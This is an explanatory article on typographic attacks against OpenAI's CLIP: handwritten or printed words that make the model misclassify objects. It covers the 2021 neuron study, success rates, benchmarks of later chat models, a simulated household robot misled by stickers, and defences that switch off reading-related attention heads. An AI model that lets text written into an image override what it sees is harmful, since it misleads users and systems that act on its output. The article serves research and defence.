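# Typographic attacks and learned biases in CLIP

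## CLIP, the 2021 study and Nick Cammarata's part in it

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It learned from pictures and their captions, and it can sort images into any categories a user describes in words. Two months later, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues examined the model's neurons, the individual units of the network, each of which has an activation, a number that rises or falls with the input. The general press reported two findings from the study and OpenAI's post announcing it. A handwritten label on an object could change how CLIP classified the object, and some neurons linked ethnic and religious groups with terrorism, illegal immigration or gorillas.

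### How OpenAI trained CLIP

Most earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark. People labeled photographs with these categories, and the network learned to predict the labels. It had no output for anything outside the list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used captions instead. They gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each.

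CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each step adjusted both encoders to move the embeddings of each image and its own caption closer together and the embeddings of mismatched images and captions further apart. A batch of N pairs contains N correct pairings and N² − N wrong ones, so each batch had more than a billion wrong ones. For each image, the loss function converts its similarities to all the captions in the batch into probabilities, then takes the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability. It does the same for each caption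 against all the images, and the final loss averages the two directions.

OpenAI had first tried the harder task of training a model to predict the caption word by word. That model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing word prediction with matching images to captions made learning another four times more efficient.

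The matching task rewards the use of anything in an image that helps identify its caption, which can include writing. A photograph of a shop front is easier to match if the encoder can use the words on the sign. Radford and colleagues list text recognition among the skills CLIP learned in training, although nobody set out to teach it to read.

### Zero-shot classification and linear probes

In zero-shot classification, CLIP chooses among classes that it never trained on as classes. The user writes a description of each one, usually in the form "A photo of a dog." The text encoder embeds the descriptions, the image encoder embeds the image, and the description with the most similar embedding wins. Suppose the image shows a dog and the user supplies three captions. The similarity scores here are invented:

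| Caption | Similarity (invented) | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.27 | 88% |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.25 | 12% |
| "A photo of a piggy bank." | 0.22 | under 1% |

The third column comes from multiplying each score in the second by a scaling factor (100 here, the highest that OpenAI allowed), taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. The probabilities also depend on which captions the user offers. If the user deletes the dog caption, the cat caption's probability rises to about 95%, although the picture still shows a dog.

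The wording of the text given to CLIP also affects its accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet uses "crane" for both a machine and a bird), and captions on the internet are seldom one word long. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a" alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. With several templates averaged together, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image network that had trained on those photographs.

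A linear probe is the more traditional way to build a classifier from such a model. Researchers leave the image encoder unchanged, run labelled images through it, and train a simple classifier on the activations. For each class, the probe learns one weight per activation, and the class's score is the weighted sum. Zero-shot classification also computes a weighted sum, but its weights come from the text encoder and require no labelled images. On average, zero-shot CLIP did as well as a probe trained on four labelled examples per class. Probes trained on all available labels did better on most datasets, typically by 10 to 25 points.

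The difference matters for typographic attacks, in which someone places words in a scene so that a model classifies it by the words instead of the object. Goh and colleagues tested these attacks on both kinds of classifier in the 2021 study. They also used linear probes as a research tool, training one that used only three neurons per ImageNet class on average. Its top five guesses included the right class only 56.4% of the time, which was poor even in 2021, but a person could look at every weight and see which neurons counted towards which class.

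### How the authors interpreted neurons

The team worked mainly on RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP, and studied the thousands of neurons in the last convolutional layer of its image encoder. To find out what a neuron responded to, they began with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly alters an image to raise the neuron's activation until the image shows something like the neuron's ideal stimulus. They also searched a large set of real images for those that activated the neuron most. Finally, they rendered English words as pictures and recorded which words activated it.

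Feature visualisation works badly on a neuron that responds to several things, because the optimised image tends to mix them or show only one. The researchers therefore developed a variant that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a linear probe on the model's lower layers to recognise the theme, then used the probe's weights to guide the optimisation.

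Neuron 244 is their best-known example. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". The authors call it a multimodal neuron because it responds to a single concept in photographs, drawings and images of written words. Such neurons can also respond to related concepts. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fires for pictures of breakfast.

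To see how typical these neurons are, the researchers checked a sample of 50 and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense separately, and 6% remained unexplained. These are the team's own judgements on a small sample, and "interpretable" is a weaker description than "multimodal", since a neuron that detects only one typeface could qualify. Individual neurons also don't account for everything the model has learned. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. CLIP also has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises, and represents them through combinations of neurons.

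### The comparison with the brain

The article opens with a 2005 study in *Nature*, in which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in the human brain through implanted electrodes. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in costume, to sketches of her, and to her written name. Goh and colleagues compared this neuron with CLIP's Spider-Man neuron and with a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier. The Inception neuron detects faces in photographs but shows no significant response to drawings of faces or to text. In this comparison, CLIP's neuron behaves more like the human neuron than like the Inception one.

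The resemblance is in what the neurons respond to, and the study offers no evidence that CLIP and the brain develop these responses in the same way. The authors' explanation for CLIP is fairly plain. Training pushed the image side to line up with language, so it developed the kind of topic features already familiar from models of text. They were wary of the term "concept neuron" because it might lead readers to see too much in these units, and preferred to think of them as a visual version of a topic. On the biological side, The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* described the significance of the 2005 work as still controversial, and the older idea of a "grandmother neuron", a cell devoted to one person, as outdated.

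### Who did what

The article has eight authors and lists five of them, including Cammarata, as affiliated with OpenAI. According to its list of contributions, Gabriel Goh led the research and first discovered the multimodal neurons. Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that activated it most. Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and proposed the typographic attacks as a line of research. Chelsea Voss tested the attacks with linear probes and zero-shot classification, and wrote the section on them. Chris Olah wrote the section on region neurons, which respond to particular parts of the world and provide much of the evidence on bias. Shan Carter worked on the early investigation and the visual presentation, and Ludwig Schubert worked on infrastructure.

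Nick Cammarata, whom the article lists as an equal contributor with Voss, drew the comparison with the brain that frames the article. Cammarata also wrote the sections on identity and emotion, and labelled more than 1,500 images to make the activation plots.

The plots address a weakness of the other methods, which mostly show what activates a neuron most strongly. For each plot, the team divided the neuron's full range of activation into equal intervals, drew the same number of images from each, and had a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations. The plot for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump used about 650 images. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump.

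Cammarata observed that negative activations, which the network's next step sets to zero, often made sense too. A neuron for mental illness, for example, went most strongly negative on exercise, sports and music events. Cammarata also observed that a neuron can respond to different things at different strengths. One Africa neuron fired most strongly for flags and country names, but at medium strength, which is far more common, it fired mainly for people's ethnicity.

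The plots have limits, some of which the article acknowledges. They show what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not how many images of that category the neuron misses. The labeller did not see the activations but knew the hypothesis, which informed the choice of categories.

The emotion work went in the other direction, starting with words and finding the neurons associated with them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* approximates CLIP's matching score as a product, *x*ᵀ*Wt*, where *x* holds the image-side activations, *t* is the embedding of a text and *W* is a fixed matrix. For any text, *Wt* then gives the weight of every image-side neuron. Using sentences about feelings as the text, Cammarata found that complex emotions broke down into simpler ones. "Bored" came out as relaxed plus grumpy, and "surprised" as celebration plus shock. The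 approximation is rough, and the team tidied the lists by hand. To check each result, they fed the model a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up.

Interpreting neurons by hand is slow, and later researchers have automated much of it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in language models. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credits Cammarata with the initial idea. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automatically generated text descriptions of CLIP neurons. They traced each neuron's effect on the output through the later layers and found that the effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images.

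### What the press put first

The first reports, on 4 March 2021, were about understanding neural networks. Fortune's *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021) opened with the discovery that single neurons can stand for concepts, as some seem to in the brain. It then discussed bias and, after that, the attack, giving the example of a dog that CLIP might mistake for a piggy bank because of the dollar signs on it. Axios's *Seeing like an AI* also opened with the neurons, and mentioned bias and deliberate disruption only in general terms. Both outlets quoted Goh and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but not Cammarata.

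By 8 March, press coverage was focusing on the handwritten label. The Verge's article, *OpenAI’s state-of-the-art machine vision AI is fooled by handwritten notes*, covered the attack first, then the neurons, and bias last. It said this particular attack was nothing to worry about for the time being, since no commercial product used CLIP. OpenAI's own post had expressed more concern, calling such attacks "far from simply an academic concern". The Guardian and Vice also led with the pen-and-paper attack. Vice gave more space to bias than The Verge had, but reported that the label on the apple said "iPad" instead of "iPod".

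## Did CLIP mistake a labelled apple for an iPod?

The most widely reported typographic attack used a Granny Smith apple with a handwritten paper label reading "iPod". OpenAI tested it with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the caption that best matches the image. For the plain apple, CLIP's top answer was "Granny Smith", with a probability of 85.6%. With the label attached, its top answer was "iPod", with 99.7%. OpenAI tried other labels too, and CLIP chose the label's text every time, according to Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper*.

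Everyone agrees that "iPod" is the wrong name for an apple, but there is disagreement about where the error arises. The writing may displace the apple in CLIP's embedding of the image. Or the embedding may record both an apple and a note, and the classifier, which must return a single name, returns the one on the note. In the second case, someone could fix the classifier without changing CLIP's image encoder.

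### Writing on a thousand photographs

To find out how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues used a program to write a piece of text on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, always in the same font and at the same eight positions. An attack succeeded if it made the target class the most likely one, unless CLIP had already put the image in that class. Without added text, 74.2% of the images were classified correctly. The classifiers were linear probes, which use no captions.

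| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | "$$$" | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives a slightly higher figure, 97%, for the most successful attacks. It compares them with adversarial patches, which are computer-designed stickers meant to make a network report, for example, a toaster. Written words worked about as well as the patches, although the researchers tested them on a different model. The researchers also noted that a six-year-old could carry out the attack without access to the model's internals.

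These rates do not measure how well a randomly chosen word would work. The team found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that responded to particular kinds of text. It found others, including "shark", "pizza" and "rifle", by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that made effective attacks. The test also included images that the probe already got wrong, so not every success turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) avoided this by testing only the 30,940 ImageNet validation images, out of 50,000, that its target model had classified correctly. It also used far more attack texts, drawing 579 from the class names.

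One example in the 2021 article shows how the probabilities shift. The image is a photograph of a chihuahua, before and after the program wrote "pizza" on it eight times:

| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 1.9% or less | 83.7% |
| Chihuahua | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Miniature pinscher | 14.3% | 0.3% or less |
| French bulldog | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Pretzel | 1.9% or less | 2.0% |
| Broccoli | 1.9% or less | 1.2% |

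CLIP had spread its first answer over many breeds of dog, so chihuahua came first with only 17.5%. Much of its later fall occurs because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Once pizza has 83.7%, the other 999 classes share the remaining 16.3%. Chihuahua gets about 9% of that remainder, roughly half its earlier share of the total. It still ranks third of 1,000 classes, so the dog still affects the result. But pretzel and broccoli now rank near the top as well, though the image contains neither the foods nor their names. The word seems to have moved the whole classification towards food, beyond adding one strong rival.

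### The case for over-abstraction

OpenAI's post gives its explanation under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". A multimodal neuron responds to an object's written name as well as to the object, so a classifier that relies on the neuron to detect the object will get much the same evidence from the word. Neuron 1330, which the researchers call the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The piggy-bank class draws on this neuron and on one for dolls and toys. When the researchers covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, the finance neuron fired and the classifier labelled the picture a piggy bank. Vice lists a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling among the other images that were classified as piggy banks when dollar signs were added.

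OpenAI thought handwritten notes might be only the most obvious case. If the model treats things that often go together as one concept, less conspicuous patterns could mislead it in the same way. In the post, OpenAI presented this as a belief and gave no measured example.

The linear probes provide good evidence for the central part of this explanation. A probe never receives class names as text and learns only from labelled photographs which activations go with each class. If the written word "meow" in an image makes the probe classify it as a Siamese cat, the image encoder must be producing similar activations for the word and the animal. Some ImageNet photographs contain writing, so a probe could have learned part of this link from them, which is plausible for a branded product such as an iPod but much less so for "meow". The choice of texts also supports the explanation, since neither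 "meow" nor "$$$" is the name of its target class.

The probes do not show that the original object is no longer represented in the embedding. A neuron for finance can fire strongly while other neurons still respond to the poodle. Goh and colleagues also did not switch off the neurons they held responsible to test whether the attacks would fail, so their account of the mechanism rests on what those neurons respond to and on the success of attacks using text suggested by those responses.

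### Does CLIP read first and look later?

Within weeks of the original article, Noever and Noever tried many variations in *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". When they wrote "bee" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. CLIP also answered "bee" when they wrote "beetle", which they describe as outside the list of available classes. This fits the idea that writing activates a concept and not just a spelling.

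Their other examples suggest that CLIP's classification depends on both the word and the picture. A small "bike" written on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence but did not change its first choice, whereas "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did. "Meat loaf" changed the classification of an empty crossword puzzle, but the same label had to be much larger when the background was full of other words. In one case, black letters changed the classification but red ones did not. When "Granny" was changed to "Grannie", CLIP classified the picture correctly, although misspelled labels did mislead it about a golf ball. CLIP also correctly classified a garden spider with writing in its web, with 81% confidence.

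Noever and Noever constructed these examples by hand and did not measure success rates, so we can't use them to determine which factors matter most. The examples do show that the written word doesn't always determine CLIP's answer. If CLIP only read the text and ignored the rest of the image, its answers would not depend so much on the size of the letters or on what else was in the picture.

### The comparison with the Stroop effect

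Goh and colleagues compared the attacks with the Stroop effect. People name the colour of ink more slowly, and make more errors, when the ink spells the name of a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The researchers gave CLIP images of this kind and had it choose the colour by zero-shot classification. According to slides on the work, the captions took the form "my favorite word, written in the color _____". CLIP's error rate was very high. The researchers note that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot take longer over a harder image.

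The Stroop comparison is a helpful description, but it doesn't settle where the error arises. People who hesitate over a Stroop card can see the colour but have difficulty choosing between two responses. If CLIP resembles them in this, the comparison supports the critics more than the authors. However, the caption in this test described the image as a written word and prompted for its colour, and CLIP still mostly gave the word, so mentioning the writing was evidently not enough to prevent the error.

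Later chat models have also had trouble with the test, but in a different way. heise online's *Stroop effect* describes experiments in which models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 named the colours of a few mismatched words correctly, but made many more errors as the list grew. The models had evidently not lost the colour information, since they could use it on a short list.

### The objection that CLIP had to give one answer

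Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, objected to OpenAI's description of the result. To him, the word "attack" suggested that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. In the test, CLIP had to caption a picture of an apple with a note on it by completing a phrase such as "an image of" with a single ImageNet class. CLIP might well represent the image as an apple with a piece of paper labelled "iPod", but it could not express that by choosing one class. Shah considered "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" too strong a claim for the evidence.

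Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, went further in a reply to Shah, arguing that these were attacks only on a very generous reading because CLIP could distinguish the apple from the note. Branwen considered CLIP's ability to read the note and connect it with the right concept a strength. Branwen also pointed out that a class name alone is often a poor description of an image, a problem OpenAI itself had reported.

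CLIP's high score for "iPod" can reasonably be defended, because CLIP learned to match images with the text that accompanied them online. If somebody posted a photograph of an apple labelled "iPod", the accompanying text would probably mention iPods, so the score is a sensible guess about the caption. It is a bad answer only if the question is which object is in the picture, and CLIP was never trained directly to answer that.

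Still, I don't think the format entirely excuses the result. "Granny Smith" was on the list of possible answers, and it was true of the image. Having to choose one answer explains why CLIP could not mention both the apple and the note, but not why it gave "iPod" 99.7% and "Granny Smith" almost nothing.

Other models facing the same choice have done much better. *CLIPPO* (2022) tested three models trained, like CLIP, to match images with text, using photographs of objects with sticky notes that named something else. The models chose the object over the word on the note in 85% to 89% of cases. A forced choice alone therefore does not produce the error, and a good deal depends on how strongly the encoder responds to writing. These models may simply have been worse at reading than OpenAI's CLIP, in which case their resistance would be little evidence of how well they represented the objects.

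### What stickers and pixels add

In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted the correct handwritten class name onto each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The result shows how well CLIP reads, but it can't show that CLIP represented the object and the word together, because a model that read only the labels would also have scored 100%.

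Fort then altered the pixels of the labelled images by amounts too small to notice, calculating each change to raise the score of a third class. These changes easily overrode both the picture and the sticker. Another sticker could switch the answer back, and more pixel changes could reverse it again. Fort concluded that a sticker should not count as a traditional adversarial attack, since traditional attacks were still possible and were stronger.

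A follow-up in which Fort confined the pixel changes to the sticker was more informative. The changes often failed to produce the intended class. In one case that Fort called typical, a bird carried a misleading label, and the probability of "bird" rose as the changes made the label harder for CLIP to read. Fort interpreted this as the label losing influence over the decision. If so, the information about the bird had been available all along. There were only a handful of examples, and Shah, who had suggested some of the experiments, did not think the results were clear-cut.

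### Can better captions remove the error?

Branwen's reply also pointed Shah to work by Noa Nabeshima, who had already found that better-worded captions made these errors significantly less frequent. Shah reported the result, without error rates, in the next issue of the newsletter and took it to demonstrate that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

The wording of captions cannot explain the success rates in the automated test, because linear probes don't use captions. But the other half of Shah's objection still applies. A probe also has to choose one class, and it learned its weights from ordinary photographs, which seldom show a chihuahua alongside the word "pizza". Nothing in that training would teach it to discount the writing.

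In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP a picture of a cat with the word "dog" written on it. The word misled CLIP when the only captions to choose from were "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat". CLIP could almost avoid the error when the options were fuller, including "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it" and the same sentence about a dog. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed to each score highlighted the cat's face for captions about a cat and the writing for captions about a word. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the vision encoder "can accurately extract complete information" and that the fault lay in the captions.

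It is fairly easy to see why the fuller captions help. Both of them mention the word "dog", so the writing raises both scores by a similar amount, and the animal decides between them. For this to work, the embedding must contain usable information about the animal. The experiment is good evidence on that point. (The colour captions in the Stroop test had no such balance, since none of them said which word was written.)

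It is much less convincing as a remedy, because the successful captions name the misleading word, and whoever runs a classifier will not know in advance what an attacker will write. Covering every combination of 1,000 objects and 1,000 written class names would take a million captions, and an attacker could still write "$$$". Cheng and colleagues showed that someone who already knows what the note says can get the right answer from the model, but their conclusion that CLIP "itself is not flawed" goes too far.

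*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* comes closer to answering this complaint. Its method inserts a learned token, which works like an extra word, before each class name in the caption. CLIP's parameters do not change, and the caption need not name the misleading word. Accuracy on attacked images improved significantly. Each image's embedding stayed the same, so the additional correct answers must have come from information already in the embedding that was not used with the ordinary captions.

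### What would decide between the two readings

*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska et al., 2022) studied more directly how the image encoder relates words to objects. CLIP could match an image of a written word with natural photographs of what the word describes, as one would expect if spelling and meaning were entangled. But it was also good at matching nonsense words, which suggests that it processes letters partly separately from their meaning. The researchers then found a projection that greatly reduced the influence of written text by keeping some directions in the embedding and discarding others.

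The encoder places a word near the thing it names, as OpenAI said and the probes confirm. It also seems to keep enough information to distinguish the word from the thing, as Shah suspected. On the evidence so far, it is fair to say that the classifier mistook the apple for an iPod, but there is little reason to think that the embedding had lost the information about the apple.

A direct test would leave the image encoder unchanged and train two probes on its final embeddings, one to name the object and one to name the written word. It should use the final embeddings because an ordinary CLIP classifier cannot use information that survives only in earlier layers. The training images would carry misleading labels, so that the object probe could not succeed by reading them. Researchers would then test both probes on words that had not appeared in training. If the object probe did as well on labelled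 images as on plain ones, the error would lie in the choice of answer, as Shah proposed. If it fell to chance, the label would have displaced the information about the object in the embedding. A result in between would measure how much information the label destroys, which neither side estimated in 2021. Later studies have come close to running this test, and recovered both the object and the word from inside CLIP.

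## Do later models still follow written labels, and can this be removed?

Most later models still follow written labels to some extent, though few do so as readily as OpenAI's CLIP. Researchers have looked for the cause in both the training data and the network itself. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin and colleagues argued that captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, which rewards a model for learning to read. Within the network, a small number of attention heads seem to carry much of the information about writing. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from some parts of the input to others.

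Both accounts can be true, since the training data could explain why a model learns to read and the attention heads how it does so. But the fixes differ. If the captions are the problem, developers should retrain the model on better ones, whereas if a few heads are responsible, anyone with a copy of the model can switch them off.

### Sticky notes beside everyday objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem with 1,162 photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The set covers 660 object labels and 206 words or phrases. For a control version, the researchers painted over the writing in the note's colour. A third version has the same words in a computer font.

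Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. The computer font lowered it by 36 points, so tests that add text with software, as the 2021 study did, may overstate the effect of a real note. Accuracy fell from 98.19% to 32.90% for RN50x4, the CLIP version whose neurons Goh and colleagues examined, which means it chose the written word about twice as often as the object.

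The average includes 13 models with little training, which the notes hardly affected. Without these models, the average drop would be about 30 points. Their accuracy changed by less than two points, and most did slightly better with the writing than without it. But they recognised the object in only 73% to 91% of the control photographs, and labels may not affect them because they never learned to read.

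### How much depends on the training data?

The benchmark includes several models with the same image encoder design, ViT-L-14, and different training data:

| Training data for ViT-L-14 | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 99.14% | 40.14% |
| CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 99.48% | 57.62% |
| LAION-2B | 99.05% | 62.53% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 99.48% | 74.68% |
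| CommonPool, filtered by LAION's method | 99.40% | 74.94% |

All five models are almost perfect on the control photographs, but they differ by up to 35 points when the writing is visible. The most informative comparison is among the three CommonPool models, which had the same amount of training on selections from one pool of web images. The CLIP filter kept the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scored as the best matches, and the model trained on them did 17 points worse than the unfiltered one. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter appears to pass on the older model's weakness, which makes sense if the older model gives high scores to pictures with their captions printed on them.

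Other comparisons are harder to interpret. LAION's filter made no difference to ViT-L-14 but lowered the smaller ViT-B-16's score by about nine points. Scores on the labelled photographs also fell with more training, from 80.10% for a ViT-B-16 that saw about 1 billion samples from the DataComp collection to 68.39% for one that saw 13 billion. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the captions in each dataset repeat visible words, so its results show that data matter but not that repeated words are the reason.

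Model design also has some effect. Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more susceptible, but the number of parameters made no clear difference. SigLIP, a later Google design that scores each image-caption pair separately, was fairly resistant. The accuracy of its ViT-B-16 version fell from 99.22% to 81.40%. Google also used its own training data, which could explain part of SigLIP's resistance. When SigLIP and CLIP were trained on the same data, SigLIP's advantage was about 12 points for the larger model but only one point for the smaller.

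### Chat models that accept images

A chat model of this kind passes the output of an image encoder to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues asked eleven or so of them what the photograph showed and gave the object and the written word as the two options. The results varied widely:

| Chat model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
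| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23% | 88.12% |
| LLaVA 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% |

Both LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scored only 33.85% as a classifier on its own. The larger LLaVA model still named the object 85% of the time, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify it. A better language model can evidently make up for much of the encoder's weakness.

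A more resistant encoder did not help in the one case the researchers tried. They trained a small LLaVA model with an encoder that scored 74.76% on its own, but the model scored only 45.48% on the labelled photographs, compared with 54.69% for the original. It also did worse on ordinary tasks, though the researchers did no tuning, so a tuned version might do better. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

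None of these figures come from the strongest models of late 2026. The defence studies published that year also used older or smaller chat models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-VL. GPT-4o's small drop suggests that a plain sticky note would seldom mislead a current frontier model in a two-choice test, but that is a guess. The model could do worse with less obvious text, or on a task that requires it to act.

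### A household robot in simulation

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested what happens when a robot acts on such a mistake. The simulated robot had to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and take it to a given place. The attacker put stickers with the name of the wanted object on surfaces such as tables and floors. If a sticker appeared in the part of the image that the robot was classifying, CLIP could give that name to the wrong object. The robot stored the name in its map of the home and kept it there after the sticker was out of view. In some runs, the robot then picked up and delivered the wrong object.

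The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in 70.0% of those that the robot would otherwise have completed in full. The researchers started with 1,199 episodes but kept only those in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker, because the robot often failed without any attack. The 95% confidence interval for the 67.8% rate is roughly 55% to 78%.

The robot's standard object detector does not respond to text in this way, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let it overrule the detector. They argue that the design resembles real robots that use CLIP, and they confirmed that one such navigation system has the same weakness. The experiment is good evidence of what a CLIP error can lead to, but much weaker evidence of how often household robots would make one.

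### How Dyslexify switches off reading

Earlier defences, such as fine-tuning and Defense-Prefix, required training. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, instead removed attention heads from five already trained CLIP-style transformers of different sizes. These models divide an image into patches and add a class token, a slot that gathers information from the patches and becomes the image's embedding.

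To find where in the network the written word becomes readable, the researchers first wrote a wrong class name on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. This is close to the test needed to settle what information CLIP encodes about a labelled apple, although the probes were trained and tested on the same 100 words.

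To rank the heads, the team then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image went to the patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy began to climb steeply only after the layers with these heads.

Dyslexify then goes down the ranking and tries switching off one head at a time, by zeroing what the head adds to the class token. A head stays off only if this improves accuracy on the labelled images and keeps accuracy on ordinary images within one percentage point of the original. The procedure stops when switching off a head would break that limit, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

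It switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model, ranging from 8 of 144 in the smallest model to 29 of 288 in the next size up. Accuracy on the labelled ImageNet-100 images rose by 16.74 to 22.06 points. The model with the largest gain went from 46.70% to 68.76%, still well below the 82.58% it scored on unlabelled images after the same edit. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images changed by less than a point in every model. The limit applied only to ImageNet-100, however, and one model lost 1.74 points on a test of aircraft types.

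Switching off components in this way provides causal evidence that the 2021 study lacked. Hufe and colleagues also gradually varied how much the selected heads attended to the image patches. The attacks became more effective as this attention increased and less effective as it decreased, which is strong evidence that these heads help cause the error.

Dyslexify also worked on a model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.10% to 62.10%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.40%.

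### Faster ways to find the heads

A head can give text a lot of attention without passing on what the text says. Two methods from 2026 therefore examine what each head sends onward. In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, did this with random sampling. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they drew many random directions in the space of its possible outputs. For each direction, they calculated how the output would change if the head gave slightly more attention to a particular patch:

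change = *A*(*V* − *F*)

Here *A* is the head's current attention to the patch, *V* is what the patch contributes along the direction, and *F* is the head's total output along it. If the patches with text account for most of the positive changes, the head is probably passing on information about the writing. Most random directions are uninformative, but a single head's output space is small enough that some of them line up with whatever the head encodes. The search used 1,280 images and took less than a minute per model. Dyslexify's search took one to seven hours on a full training set, although a much smaller sample gave nearly the same result.

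*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), from the same group in November, trains a dictionary of features for each head and needs no labels. A feature probably represents a kind of object if it is activated by images that CLIP represents as similar, and probably represents text if those images have little in common except some writing. This version also adds a gate that switches a head off only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text.

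These average accuracies for five models come from the November study, except for the July method's row, which comes from the earlier paper. RTA-100 and PAINT contain images of objects with misleading text. The last column uses ImageNet-100 images with text added by an image generator.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
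| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| November method | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| November method with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The November method's largest gain was 46.9 points, for one model on a small set of sticky-note photographs, but on the three sets in the table it did no better than the simpler July method. Its main advantage is the gate, which nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. For the largest model, the gate cut that loss from 3.3 points to 0.4. The choice of heads clearly matters. When the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads, accuracy on labelled images changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

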